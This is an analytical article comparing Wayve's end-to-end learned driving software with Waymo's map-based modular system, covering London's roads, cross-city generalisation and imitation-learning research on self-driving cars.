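Kendall believes Wayve can expand quickly because it doesn't need to map roads or write code for local peculiarities, Reuters reported. Wayve says it drove in more than 500 cities within a year without first tuning the system to them, according to DM News' *Wayve secures $1.5bn to scale global autonomy platform*. But driving in a city for a demonstration requires much less than running a daily service there.

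Surveying the streets may also be the easy part of mapping. If a city has 9,000 miles of streets and survey cars average 12 miles per hour, ten cars working eight hours a day could drive every street once in under two weeks. Processing and checking the map probably take much longer, but Waymo has not said how long. Mapping hasn't kept it from operating in more than 15 American cities.

Waymo would have other work to do in a new city even if it didn't need a map. According to Waymo, its staff drove tens of thousands of miles manually in London before the software began driving under supervision, and the company used that experience to train the software in a simulated London. Wayve had also practised in London for years before launching there.

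Both designs need ongoing upkeep. A mistake in an HD map affects only the streets where the map is wrong, and correcting it is unlikely to change how the cars drive elsewhere. Wayve has no HD map to maintain, but any retraining can change how its cars drive everywhere, so it has to test each release broadly. Dickmann, who worked on older modular systems, recalled that each new region or vehicle model meant redoing part of the engineering and the safety case. Wayve hopes to avoid most of that work by adapting one base model.

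Estimates of sensor costs vary widely. Autocar reported outside estimates starting at about $30,000 for a Waymo Jaguar, while Ara put the extra cost of lidar as high as $100,000. *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (newmobility.news, 2026) reported that, according to Waymo, the equipment on its newest cars costs under $20,000 per vehicle, less than half the cost of the earlier equipment. In its own announcement that month, Waymo (2026) mentioned lower costs but gave no price.

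Wayve's figure of $1,000 to $2,000 is still far lower, though the figures may not cover the same parts. The gap matters less for a robotaxi than for a family car. A robotaxi that makes 20 trips a day for five years makes 36,500 trips, so an extra $18,000 adds about 50 cents to each. The buyer of a family car would have to pay the $18,000 upfront, which could make the system impossible to sell. Wayve wants to license its software to carmakers, so it has more reason than Waymo to keep sensors cheap.

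### What happens when something breaks

Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Glare from a low sun may blind a camera, for example, but it won't stop radar from detecting a lorry. An HD map can provide the position of a stop line under snow, but it can't show whether a child has run into the road.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot make up for something the sensors failed to detect. When Waymo removed one or more types of sensor while training its models, visibility got much worse. Waymo didn't say how much worse or in which conditions, and the result doesn't settle whether a camera and radar system could be safe enough at lower speeds.

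Besides duplicate sensors, Waymo's cars have a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, and independent collision-avoidance systems that can brake if the main system doesn't respond. They also have backup steering, braking and power systems. A driverless car needs these backups because nobody is there to take over. Wayve hasn't published a similar list for the London Mustangs, which have a person at the wheel.

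### Tracing a mistake

In *AI Transparency*, Drew Bagnell (2024) of Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving lorries, imagined a vehicle that fails to move off at a green light. If the system has readable steps, engineers can check whether it failed to detect the traffic light, got the colour wrong, predicted that another driver would run a red light, or had the correct information and still made a poor choice. In a network without such steps, Bagnell argued, engineers can only find more data, retrain the network and hope that this fixes the problem.

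Engineers can test a learned system by editing a recording and seeing whether the car's path changes, but they have to guess which details to edit. A list of objects gives them a much better place to start.

Bagnell also argued that readable steps greatly reduce testing. Suppose a traffic light can look 20 different ways, other vehicles can behave in 50 ways and pedestrians in 30. Testing every combination would take 30,000 cases, while testing each part separately would take only 100. The reduction is smaller in practice because the parts affect one another. If a bus hides the light, for example, the whole system could fail even though it passed both the light test and the vehicle test.

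Readable steps don't explain everything either. Bagnell compared them to a driver who can say "I thought the light was red" but not why. In the freeway recall, Waymo could identify two faults, one in recognising roadworks and one in setting priorities. Waymo began updating the software about four weeks after the May incidents.

### Would a learned system need endless patches?

In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Urmson (2024), Aurora's co-founder and a former leader of the Google project that became Waymo, made a stronger objection to systems that rely only on end-to-end learning. He argued that human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a network that imitates them will too. The developers then add code to make the car stop, another bad habit appears, and they add more code. Urmson expected this "whack-a-mole" to end in a mass of code that nobody could maintain. He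 predicted that any system described as end-to-end either wasn't really end-to-end or wouldn't stay that way.

Aurora instead writes the firm rules of the road into its system from the beginning and lets the system learn everything else from expert drivers. The lorry would have to stop at a red light, for example, even if drivers in the recordings had not. The system would learn how to respond when another driver cuts in, because the traffic code has no exact rule for that.

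FreightWaves' *Dueling approaches to AI in autonomous trucking* presented Urmson's post as one side of an argument with Waabi, a Canadian rival in self-driving lorries. Urmson did not mention Wayve, but the article named it and Tesla as other companies pursuing end-to-end systems. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's chief executive, wrote that a single system capable of human-like reasoning could handle situations it had never met.

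Wayve's answer is similar. Kendall told Autocar that no training set will include everything, so the system has to learn general concepts and apply them to new things. On this view, a network that has learned what a stop sign is for won't need separate corrections for signs behind a hedge, on a hill or held by a workman. Badrinarayanan complains that programmed safety logic becomes brittle. By that argument, Urmson's objection also applies to rules, since anyone who relies on them has to keep adding exceptions too.

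Urmson is probably right about stop signs, because more recordings of ordinary drivers would only train the network to imitate their rolling stops more closely. Wayve could select recordings of drivers who stop fully or add a penalty for failing to stop, but someone would still have to notice the problem and correct it. Kendall himself has said that more data alone isn't enough. So a learned system may well also need its faults fixed one at a time, through changes to its training data.

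Urmson's conclusion that this leads to unmaintainable code is less convincing. A correction made through training doesn't add code, and it can improve the car's behaviour in many related situations. It can also make its behaviour worse in others, but that is a different problem. Built-in rules don't end the need for patches, since Waymo had to correct its software after the freeway incidents even though it had a validation layer.

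Firm rules also depend on perception. A rule to stop at red lights won't stop the car if the system misidentifies a red light as green. And some rules that look absolute have exceptions. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, a car that stays stopped blocks the traffic the officer is trying to move.

One clear advantage of rules is that they are easy to change and enforce. If a London council lowers a street's speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour, Waymo can change the number in its map, and a separate check can reject any path that is too fast. A system without an HD map has to read the new sign or get the limit from an ordinary map, and its network then has to keep the car within the limit. A simple speed check on the output of Wayve's network would solve this problem, and Hawke and colleagues proposed narrow checks of that kind in 2021. If Wayve uses several of them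 in its driverless cars, Urmson will have been partly right about "pure" end-to-end systems, though not about the quagmire.

Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the argument, such as how many faults each company corrects per release, how many return, and how many corrections cause new faults. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar" at its scale. This deserves some weight because Waymo has more experience of driverless service than its rivals. But Waymo has not released the tests, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop but would not call either technology safer.

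### Maps, sensors and training are separate choices

The two designs have moved towards each other. Waymo now dismisses the old collection of specialised programs as "modular spaghetti". In October 2024 its head of research, Drago Anguelov, still described a Waymo Foundation Model as an "opportunity" (Waymo, 2024). That month its researchers published EMMA, an experimental model that planned paths directly from camera images. By December 2025 the Foundation Model was the basis of the company's driving software.

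Waymo also now describes the HD map as one more input, a kind of memory that the car uses alongside its sensors. Wayve uses a route from an ordinary map, has radar on its London cars and says its system can work with lidar. Its engineers talk about a "safety map" and functional safety, so they don't think a network alone is enough either.

The term "end-to-end" causes part of the confusion. Bagnell noted that some researchers use it for any system whose parts can all be trained together, even if those parts have separate tasks. Waymo's Foundation Model fits that description. Others use it to mean a single network with no readable steps inside, the design that Thirumalai and Urmson criticise. Wayve's system seems closer to this second meaning.

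A company that builds a robotaxi can decide independently whether to use an HD map, which sensors to install, and whether to train the driving system as a whole. An end-to-end network could take an HD map as an extra input, and a modular stack could work without one by detecting lane lines while driving. Nissan plans to install a lidar unit in its first production car with Wayve's software, but this won't give the car an HD map.

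| Company | Map | Sensors | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | HD map, used as one input | Cameras, radar and lidar | Large models trained together, with readable steps and a separate check |
| Wayve in London | Ordinary map for the route | Cameras and radar | One network trained as a whole |
| Tesla | No HD map, by its own account | Cameras only | End-to-end |
| Baidu | HD map | Cameras, radar and lidar | Learned models, but how far it trains them together is unclear |

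Tesla takes a similar approach to Wayve on maps and training but has removed more sensors. Axios read Waymo's defence of lidar as aimed mainly at Tesla, and much of it is less persuasive against a Wayve car with radar. Baidu's robotaxis in China use maps and sensors more like Waymo's.

If Waymo starts driverless rides in London, comparing its record with Wayve's won't by itself show how much HD maps matter, because the cars will also differ in their sensors and safety checks, and perhaps in whether anyone is at the wheel. To find out what the map contributes, Waymo would have to run the same car on the same streets with the map switched off.

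## Why London's streets were treated as a test

The companies and the press have presented London as an unusually hard place for software to drive. Uber described its roads as some of the world's most complex, and the Associated Press reported that its narrow, convoluted streets pose unique challenges to robotaxis. If they are right, success in London should be stronger evidence of the software's ability than success in an easier city. How much stronger depends on which parts of London driving are hard and how much the software has practised there.

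### What a car meets in London

In *Self-driving taxis hit London*, Chan (2026) contrasted London's street plan, a spiderweb dating back to Roman times, with the grids of San Francisco and Phoenix. On a grid, "turn left" nearly always identifies one street. Where five old streets meet at uneven angles, there may be two left turns, one sharp and one slight, and the software has to work out which one the route follows. Wayve's 2019 network could not have done this because it received only the commands straight, left and right.

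Wrong turns are also harder to correct in London than on a grid, where a car that misses its turn can usually take the next one and rejoin its route a block later. London has as many dead ends as roundabouts, according to The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London’s chaotic roads?* (2026), and a car that enters a dead end may have to turn round between parked vehicles.

Chan's headline mentions the Knowledge, the training in which black-cab drivers spend years memorising hundreds of routes. The Knowledge is a poor measure of how hard London is for software, because a satnav can supply the route and the hard part is driving along the street.

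Many residential streets have parked cars on both sides and only one lane between them. When two drivers meet halfway, one has to pull into a gap or reverse, and they often settle who gives way by flashing their headlights. Under the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, a flash means only "I am here", but many drivers use it to mean "you go first". Software that follows the official meaning may wait for a driver who is waiting for it, but treating a flash as an invitation may send the car towards someone who meant it as a warning.

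At a roundabout, a driver gives way to traffic from the right and joins when there is a big enough gap. Extra caution gets expensive quickly. Suppose cars pass the entry at random, one every three seconds on average, and the waiting car needs a gap of $T$ seconds. Its average wait in seconds is then

$$3\left(e^{T/3}-1\right)-T$$

A driver who accepts a four-second gap waits about four seconds, while one who wants six seconds waits 13 and one who wants eight waits 32. Real traffic arrives in bunches, so the exact figures will differ, but a slightly overcautious car can still hold up a whole junction. Witnesses for the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) described problems including hesitation and unexpected manoeuvres.

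Zebra crossings usually have no traffic lights. Drivers must give way to anyone who has stepped onto one, and since 2022, under the Highway Code, they should also give way to people waiting to cross. A woman at the kerb looking at her phone might be waiting to cross or waiting for a friend. A driver has to judge from small cues, such as which way she is facing and whether she glances at the traffic. On a busy shopping street, a car that stops for everyone standing near a crossing will barely move.

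Passing a cyclist takes more room than an ordinary traffic lane provides. The Highway Code asks drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 miles per hour. If the outer edge of the bicycle is one metre from the kerb, a car 2.1 metres wide needs 4.6 metres of road. In a lane 3.2 metres wide, the car has to cross the centre line by 1.4 metres, so it must stay behind the bicycle while a bus comes the other way. If the cyclist then swings out to pass a second bus at a stop just as that bus indicates to pull away, the car has to allow for both the cyclist and the bus moving into its path.

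The charity Cycling UK also worries about rarer cases. In *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, it asks how the technology would respond to a rider swerving round a pothole, or to a disabled person on a handcycle. A handcycle can be much lower than a bicycle, and few training recordings are likely to include one.

Pedestrians in Britain may legally cross most streets wherever they like. Steven McNamara, who leads an association of black-cab drivers, told Chan that it is "virtually impossible to drive anywhere" in London without somebody walking in front of you. McNamara's members compete with robotaxis, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty. The legal contrast with San Francisco is also weaker than it sounds, because since 2023 police in California have been able to fine jaywalkers only when there is an immediate danger of a collision.

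The pedestrian most at risk may be one the car cannot detect in time. At 20 miles per hour, even a car that reacts instantly needs about six metres to stop. If someone walks out from behind a stationary bus four metres ahead, the car will hit them unless it has already slowed down. It therefore has to slow down for the bus, before any pedestrian appears.

Roadworks can change a street overnight. Workers may cover the permanent traffic lights and put a temporary signal on a trolley a few metres away, while the old lane markings still lead into a barrier. If the works close the road, yellow signs may show a diversion while the satnav still directs the car through the closure.

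These examples show which skills a car needs but not how often it needs them, and driving through one difficult roundabout a week is very different from driving through ten an hour.

### Ten times as many as San Francisco?

Kendall told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as "cities like San Francisco", and more than ten times the roadworks. In an earlier newspaper interview, he put the ratios at about 11 for cyclists and pedestrians and 20 for roadworks. It isn't clear where these figures come from, or whether he meant totals for each city or the number a car meets per mile.

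If Kendall meant totals, the comparison is much less impressive than it sounds. London has a little over nine million residents and San Francisco a little over 800,000, so if Londoners walked and cycled as much as San Franciscans, London would have about 11 times as many pedestrians and cyclists. That matches Kendall's figure, though the match may be a coincidence. Greater London also covers about 13 times the area, 600 square miles against 47, so its residents are slightly more spread out on average.

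The same applies to roadworks. London covers 13 times the area of San Francisco, so 10 times as many roadworks would mean fewer per square mile, while 20 times as many would mean about 50% more.

A tenfold difference per mile driven would be a much stronger claim. It would mean that a car passing 30 people per mile in San Francisco would pass more than 300 in London. That is easy to believe if Oxford Street is compared with a quiet residential district near the Pacific, but harder to believe if the two busy city centres are compared. David Wong, of the British motor industry's trade association, told The National that downtown San Francisco was "quite chaotic, and hilly" when he rode through it in a Waymo at rush hour.

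Wayve has driven in both London and the San Francisco area, so it could settle the matter by publishing how many pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks its cameras pick up per mile in each place, along with the routes and times of day.

Even if the tenfold figure is correct, it does not make London ten times as hard to drive in. The car may not need to respond to thirty people walking along a wide pavement, but it does need to respond to one person stepping off the kerb. Counting how often the car has to slow down or steer for somebody would be more useful than counting everyone in view.

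### Does success in London carry over?

The argument for treating London as a test is roughly that its streets often present most of the difficult situations a car meets in other cities, and that Wayve's software handles them without an HD map or rules written for London. The conclusion is that the software must have learned driving skills that aren't tied to London, so it should be able to handle most other cities. Uber comes close to this argument when it credits Wayve's approach with letting the software "scale and adapt to complex environments".

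The lack of an HD map is weak evidence that a car lacks local knowledge, because the car can also gain that knowledge through training. Uber's launch announcement describes Wayve's technology as "specifically trained" on London's roads since 2018.

For example, the left lane at a junction in Camden might become a bus lane just after the lights, so local drivers move right early. A network trained on hundreds of recordings from that junction could learn to move right whenever the cameras show a particular pub on the corner. The car wouldn't need a map to do this, but learning to respond to that pub wouldn't help it drive in Leeds.

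Wayve hasn't shown how much its system's driving in London depends on familiarity with the streets in its training data. It could test this by excluding every recording from one borough from the training data, then comparing how often safety drivers intervene there and in similar boroughs. A small difference would be good evidence that the network had learned general driving skills.

I expect much of the skill to carry over, because a person stepping off a kerb looks about the same in Madrid as in London.

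 Crowds, cyclists and oncoming vans are common to most large cities, and a system that copes with them in London has learned something valuable.

Cities also differ in the kinds of driving they require. London traffic is slow, and the Wayve car that carried Chan cruised at 19 miles per hour, just under the limit. The Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 12 metres at 20 miles per hour and 96 metres at 70, so a car on a motorway has to detect a hazard eight times as far away. Britain also has no four-way stops, the American junctions where drivers take turns in order of arrival, and London rarely has deep snow.

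A company with years of experience in busy American cities can still have trouble on motorways, even though they have no pedestrians, cyclists or roundabouts. Robinson (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, that Waymo had temporarily stopped driving on motorways across the United States after a series of incidents.

The London Assembly's Transport Committee noted that operators base their safety claims on results from American cities, and it was unconvinced that those results would hold on London's roads. For the same reason, results from London may not hold in Chicago. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims themselves.

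Cycling UK wants operators to show that their cars can mix safely with other road users "in each location" before they open there. This would remove part of the commercial advantage Wayve hopes to gain from not having to prepare each city separately, but it seems reasonable until someone publishes good evidence of how well these systems transfer between cities.

### Waymo's London programme

London tests how well Waymo's driving system transfers to a different country, as well as how it handles dense traffic. Waymo's driverless services are all in American cities, where traffic keeps right. The company has some practice with driving on the left, because it took its first cars to Tokyo in 2025. Herger (2026) pointed out in *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027* that traffic there keeps left and the streets are much narrower than in the United States.

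Waymo also prepares each city with mapping, manual driving and simulation. Success in London would therefore show that this preparation works abroad, but would be weak evidence of what Waymo's software could do in a city it had never driven in.

That evidence is arriving later than Waymo planned. In October 2025 the company said it would bring driverless rides to London, and in January it was still promising them for 2026, according to Parking Review's *The future of road safety?* (2026). Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* that Waymo had scheduled a passenger pilot for April and a commercial service for September.

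The test fleet may be much bigger than Wayve's passenger fleet. In June the London Assembly (2026) put it at 100 vehicles and said that Waymo was testing with a driver at the wheel.

On 15 September, Popa reported that no operator had permission to sell driverless rides in London. Three public bodies, including TfL, have to approve a service first. In October, the London Assembly said companies still hoped to launch before the end of the year, but TfL had given no date for the guidance it will use to decide whether to consent.

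We can learn little about Waymo's software from the delay. Anonymous sources had told the Financial Times that TfL was to blame for not producing its guidelines. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, found that infighting at TfL, politics at City Hall and the limits of the technology all contributed. Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, said in July that she did not think there was a rush to publish.

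Herbert (2026), in *Driverless robotaxis hit the streets of London*, called Wayve's launch a setback for Waymo and Baidu. The launch certainly hurt their publicity, but Waymo wants to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and Wayve doesn't have permission for that either.

Waymo can open new cities quickly where regulators allow it. In the first half of September 2026 alone, it began public rides in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. It had spent months mapping Las Vegas first, so mapping slows each opening but does not prevent several at once. However, opening in these cities is a smaller step than opening in London, because they are all in the same country, their traffic keeps to the same side of the road, and most of their traffic rules are the same.

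### Wayve's drives in 500 cities

The most relevant evidence on whether Wayve's software works in new cities comes from outside London. In February, Wayve (2026) announced that within a year it had driven in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan "zero-shot", meaning without first tuning the software to any of them.

Only some of the cities were new to the software. Wayve had no local data from 219 of them, less than 10 kilometres of driving from 260, and less than 100 kilometres from "a further 81". If these groups don't overlap, they add up to 560 cities. If the 260 include the 219, they add up to 341, and Wayve had at least 100 kilometres of data from each of the other cities, roughly 160 or more.

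On either reading, only 219 cities were certainly absent from the training data. The difference between no data and under 10 kilometres of it may not matter much, since 10 kilometres is about half an hour of urban driving and far too little to learn a city's streets.

A more serious problem is that a new city can be very similar to a familiar one. Wayve trains on data from over 70 countries. A network trained on many recordings of Stuttgart and Frankfurt should encounter little that is new in Mannheim. Its first city in a country with unfamiliar signs and driving habits would be a much harder test, but both cities would count equally in the total number of cities.

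The order of the visits could matter too. Wayve described testing a single global model, but Kendall has said the company updates its base model about every month. If the tests used successive versions, recordings from the first German cities could have improved the model's driving in the later ones.

Wayve's announcement did not include routes, distances or intervention rates, so it is unclear how much the system achieved in each city. In Lyon, for example, a car might have driven 15 kilometres on wide roads on a Sunday morning with three interventions, or 150 kilometres through the centre on weekdays with none. Five hundred cities in a year is about ten a week, which suggests short visits unless Wayve used many cars.

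It also matters who chose the routes, because engineers who studied a city beforehand could avoid its tramlines or worst junction without changing the software. The announcement doesn't describe how the cars were supervised, but Wayve's other road tests have had backup drivers, so these probably did too. If so, the tests can't show that the cars would have managed without them.

The most useful comparison would be between intervention rates in familiar and unfamiliar cities, with the same software and the same instructions to safety drivers. If the cars needed one intervention per 100 kilometres in London and two in new cities, most of the skill would have transferred. If they needed 20 in new cities, years of practice in London would explain much of their success in London.

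### The United States, Germany and Japan

Wayve has driven in the United States and Germany, where traffic keeps right. Kendall gave a demonstration in Silicon Valley, and Dickmann's ride took place near Stuttgart. These drives show that the software isn't limited to British roads, but two drives can't establish how often it fails. Longer operations abroad could provide better evidence.

Waymo plans to open in Munich in 2027, according to *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027* (Holt, 2026). In August, Waymo was about to begin mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). That would give Waymo between four and sixteen months to prepare, whereas Wayve claims that it needs no city-specific engineering.

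Tokyo may offer the best comparison. Wayve and Uber plan to start there in late 2026, and Waymo aims to follow in 2027 with the taxi app GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu. Neither Wayve nor Waymo has practised in Tokyo for as long as Wayve has in London.

The comparison will still be uneven. Wayve comes from a country that also drives on the left, and it is working with Nissan, which expects to sell cars with Wayve's software in Japan from the 2027 financial year. Waymo will have been testing in Tokyo for about two years when it opens there. To judge how well either system transfers, outsiders would need to know how far each company drove in Tokyo before opening, how much of that driving it used for training, and how the intervention rate changed over that period.

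## What experiments and simulation show about learned driving

Wayve has not published intervention rates for its current software, but it published some for a research car in 2019. That research was one of three early experiments, between 2018 and 2022, that Wayve described in enough detail for outsiders to judge. Other companies and universities have since run much larger studies. None of this work measured the software in the London cars. It is mainly useful for showing how driving networks fail and which tests catch the failures.

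### Wayve's early experiments

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to teach a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to follow a lane. The reward was the distance the car drove before a human took over. The car had one camera and practised on 250 metres of private road. An attempt ended if the car went faster than 10 kilometres per hour.

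After 35 attempts over 37 minutes, the car needed one takeover to drive the road. The researchers then added a second network that compressed each camera image into a short summary. With it, the car drove the whole road by itself after 11 attempts and less than 200 metres of practice. A car that held the wheel straight needed 11 takeovers, so the network had learned something about bends.

This experiment was much simpler than driving in London. The road had no junctions, and if another driver wanted to use it, the researchers could discard the attempt. The successful test was one run of 250 metres, which takes about 90 seconds at the top speed. Kendall and colleagues pointed out that the reward also becomes less useful as the car improves. A car that needs help every 20 metres can learn from 50 interventions per kilometre, but one that needs help every 1,000 kilometres has almost none to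 learn from.

In a 2019 imitation experiment, Hawke and colleagues tested nine versions of their network on real city streets, using two routes of about a kilometre each with many junctions. Neither route was in the training data, although some sections overlapped with it. The car drove an average of 222 metres between interventions with one camera and 306 metres with three. At the three-camera rate, a five-kilometre taxi ride would need about 16 interventions.

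The cars also followed another vehicle that stopped from time to time. The best version stopped behind it in 81 percent of attempts, a rate that would be unsafe for a taxi.

The network drove only 30 metres between interventions when all of it was trained together from scratch, compared with 222 metres when its image-reading part was pretrained. The researchers had far too few recordings for a network to learn what streets look like in every kind of light. Wayve now has far more recordings, so this result may not apply to its current training.

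*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) added a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will unfold given what the car does. Its system, MILE, summarises the scene in 512 numbers. In training, MILE learned to copy an expert's actions, draw the scene from above, and predict its next summary before the next image arrived.

The system could keep driving for short periods without camera images, and its performance held up when it did so for as much as 30 percent of a trip. It could also predict more than one future from the same moment. At a green light, for example, it predicted one future in which the car drove through and another in which the light changed and the car stopped.

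MILE learned from 32 hours of driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The "expert" was a program with perfect information about its surroundings. In a simulated town where it had not trained, MILE scored 61.1 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for the best earlier system and 88.4 for the expert.

That score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for infractions such as hitting pedestrians. MILE completed 97 percent of its routes but scored 63 for avoiding infractions, while the best earlier system scored 73 and another scored 77. The researchers wrote that MILE beat earlier work on all metrics, but that is wrong for the infraction score. The comparison with the system that scored 77 is a little unfair to MILE, because that system completed less than half of its routes and so had fewer chances to hit anything.

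### Small errors that compound

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) worked out how badly a network's small mistakes can compound once they lead it into situations outside its training data. Bagnell later argued for readable steps at Aurora.

Suppose the network has a chance $e$ of doing the wrong thing in any one of $T$ steps. If it has learned only from the expert's own driving, the expected number of extra faulty steps can grow as fast as $T^2e$. If it has also learned from corrections in situations its own driving leads to, that number grows only in proportion to $Te$, under conditions explained below.

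At Wayve's ten cycles a second, one minute is 600 steps. If the network gets one step in a thousand wrong, then, up to constants,

$$T^2e = 600^2 \times 0.001 = 360 \qquad\text{and}\qquad Te = 600 \times 0.001 = 0.6$$

The first figure would mean the car was doing the wrong thing for 36 seconds of every minute. The second is less than one faulty step a minute.

The square appears because one mistake can spoil every step after it. The car has 600 chances to make its first mistake, and each one could ruin up to 600 steps. The figure of 360 is an upper limit. Even if the car never recovers from a mistake, it averages about 149 faulty steps per minute at this error rate, because 55 percent of minutes contain no mistake and in the others the first mistake usually comes partway through.

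Real cars usually recover from small errors. A car ten centimetres off its line is still in a familiar situation, so the network will probably steer it back.

The figure of 0.6 is also optimistic, because it assumes that the network is wrong only once in a thousand steps even in the awkward situations, which are harder to drive in, and that a good driver could quickly undo any mistake. If each mistake takes ten steps to undo, the figure rises to 6. If a mistake puts the car against a wall, nobody can undo it quickly, and corrections may not improve on the $T^2e$ bound.

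Ross and colleagues proposed a way to collect the corrections. The network drives, an expert marks what it should have done at each moment, and the researchers add these examples to the training data and train it again. They tried this in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were so similar. With the correction method, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

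A network trained by plain imitation to play Super Mario Bros. often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it imitated always jumped well before reaching one, so the training data never showed how to get free. A London robotaxi might have the same trouble if it stopped 20 centimetres behind a parked van. Good drivers leave themselves room to pull out, so few recordings show how to reverse first.

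A Wayve safety driver who takes over provides this kind of correction, but only for the few seconds after the takeover. Letting a poor network make many more mistakes on public roads would be dangerous, so researchers usually let it make them in simulation.

*LaWanle* (2026) describes a network that drove through 719 simulated scenes while a program marked a path back to the lane from each position the car reached. In further scenes, the researchers gave the network a route that was up to three metres out of place and moved the car up to two metres off its line. This seems useful practice for any car that follows an ordinary satnav. The correcting program used a map, so a network may learn from a map in training even if it drives without one.

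Other methods don't need an expert at every step. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) lets a network's predicted paths drift and then trains it to return to what the recorded driver did. Reinforcement learning also lets a network practise in situations that its own actions create, but according to *OPTED* (2026) it typically needs orders of magnitude more practice than learning from examples. Each step of that practice needs new simulated camera images, so it takes a lot of computing.

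### Copying the wrong signal

Wayve's 2019 car, which copied its own speed and could not set off, was a case of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the general problem using a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the light is visible in the training images, a network can learn to brake whenever it is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car won't brake for a pedestrian.

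A London version might involve a queue at traffic lights. The car ahead nearly always moves off just after the lights turn green, so a network could learn to follow that car and give too little weight to the lights. It would drive well until the car ahead jumped a red light, and could then follow it through.

Information about the past makes this more likely. De Haan and colleagues pointed to an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's recent positions. That network was better at predicting human driving it had not trained on. But when the networks drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

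More recordings of the same kind won't solve this problem, because the dashboard light comes on with the brakes in all of them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) analyses a case in which copying the input solves the imitation task exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

de Haan and colleagues suggested training one network that can drive with any combination of its inputs hidden, then trying the combinations to find out which inputs it really needs. If the car drives better with the dashboard light hidden, the network should ignore the light. With ten separate inputs there are 1,024 combinations, and a camera image doesn't come divided into neat inputs such as "light" and "pedestrian". The random noise that Hawke and colleagues used is easier to apply to many inputs but doesn't reveal what the network is relying on.

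In 2022, MILE received speed as an input and still completed nearly all of its simulated routes. But as of November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* called this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Each known case has needed its own fix or an expensive expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Wayve's engineers therefore probably have to look for these shortcuts one by one.

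### Why good scores on recordings can mislead

An *open-loop* test compares the path a network plans with the path a human driver took in a recording. A *closed-loop* test lets the network drive, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. Open-loop tests are much cheaper because they need no car or simulator, but they can miss both of the failures just described.

Suppose a network always steers slightly too far left, so the car drifts five centimetres towards the kerb every second. In an open-loop test, each new plan starts from the human driver's recorded position, so the error always looks tiny. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off its line after 20 seconds.

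Open-loop tests can also give the network a bad score for a reasonable choice, such as planning a safe pass when the human driver waited behind a cyclist. And other road users in a recording can't react to the network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, gives similar reasons for the disagreement between the two kinds of test and warns that closed-loop results depend on the details of the simulator.

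In Wayve's 2019 tests on real streets, two networks had almost the same average error on recordings, 0.095 and 0.099, but the one with the lower error drove 26 metres between interventions, while the other drove 154. Differences between the three best networks were much smaller, and each needed only about 20 interventions in total, so their order could easily be due to chance.

Researchers have found similar reversals in simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five networks, and the one that stayed closest to the recordings did not drive best. The network that drove best succeeded in 47 percent of its simulated drives. But the network that did worst on the recordings also drove worst, so an open-loop test can at least weed out very poor systems.

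Newer open-loop tests check whether the planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress, rather than only measuring its distance from a recorded path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared scores from one such test, NAVSIM, with closed-loop results for eight systems. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means both tests put the systems in the same order. This is encouraging, but eight systems is a small sample and the closed-loop test was also a simulation.

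The collision part of the open-loop score correlated much less with performance on complete drives (0.45) than the progress part did (0.83). One reason is that very cautious systems did well on recordings but ran out of time when they had to finish a drive.

A system's record scores on different tests can also give very different impressions of how well it drives. *Latent-WAM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported record results for its system on two tests. The system scored 89.3 on the newer version of NAVSIM but completed only 45.9 percent of the route in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator. Somebody who saw only the first score would expect a much better driver, though the scales differ and HUGSIM may be harder.

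### Does more driving data help?

In Wayve's 2019 experiment, the single-camera network drove better when the researchers trained it on more data. It travelled 44 metres between interventions when trained on a quarter of their recordings, 67 on half, 154 on three quarters and 222 on all of them.

These results are especially valuable because they come from real streets, but some of the improvement may have come from using newer data rather than more of it. The smaller training sets contained only the oldest recordings. The researchers collected the data in winter and tested the car in spring, and they noticed that all the networks drove better in conditions like those in the training data.

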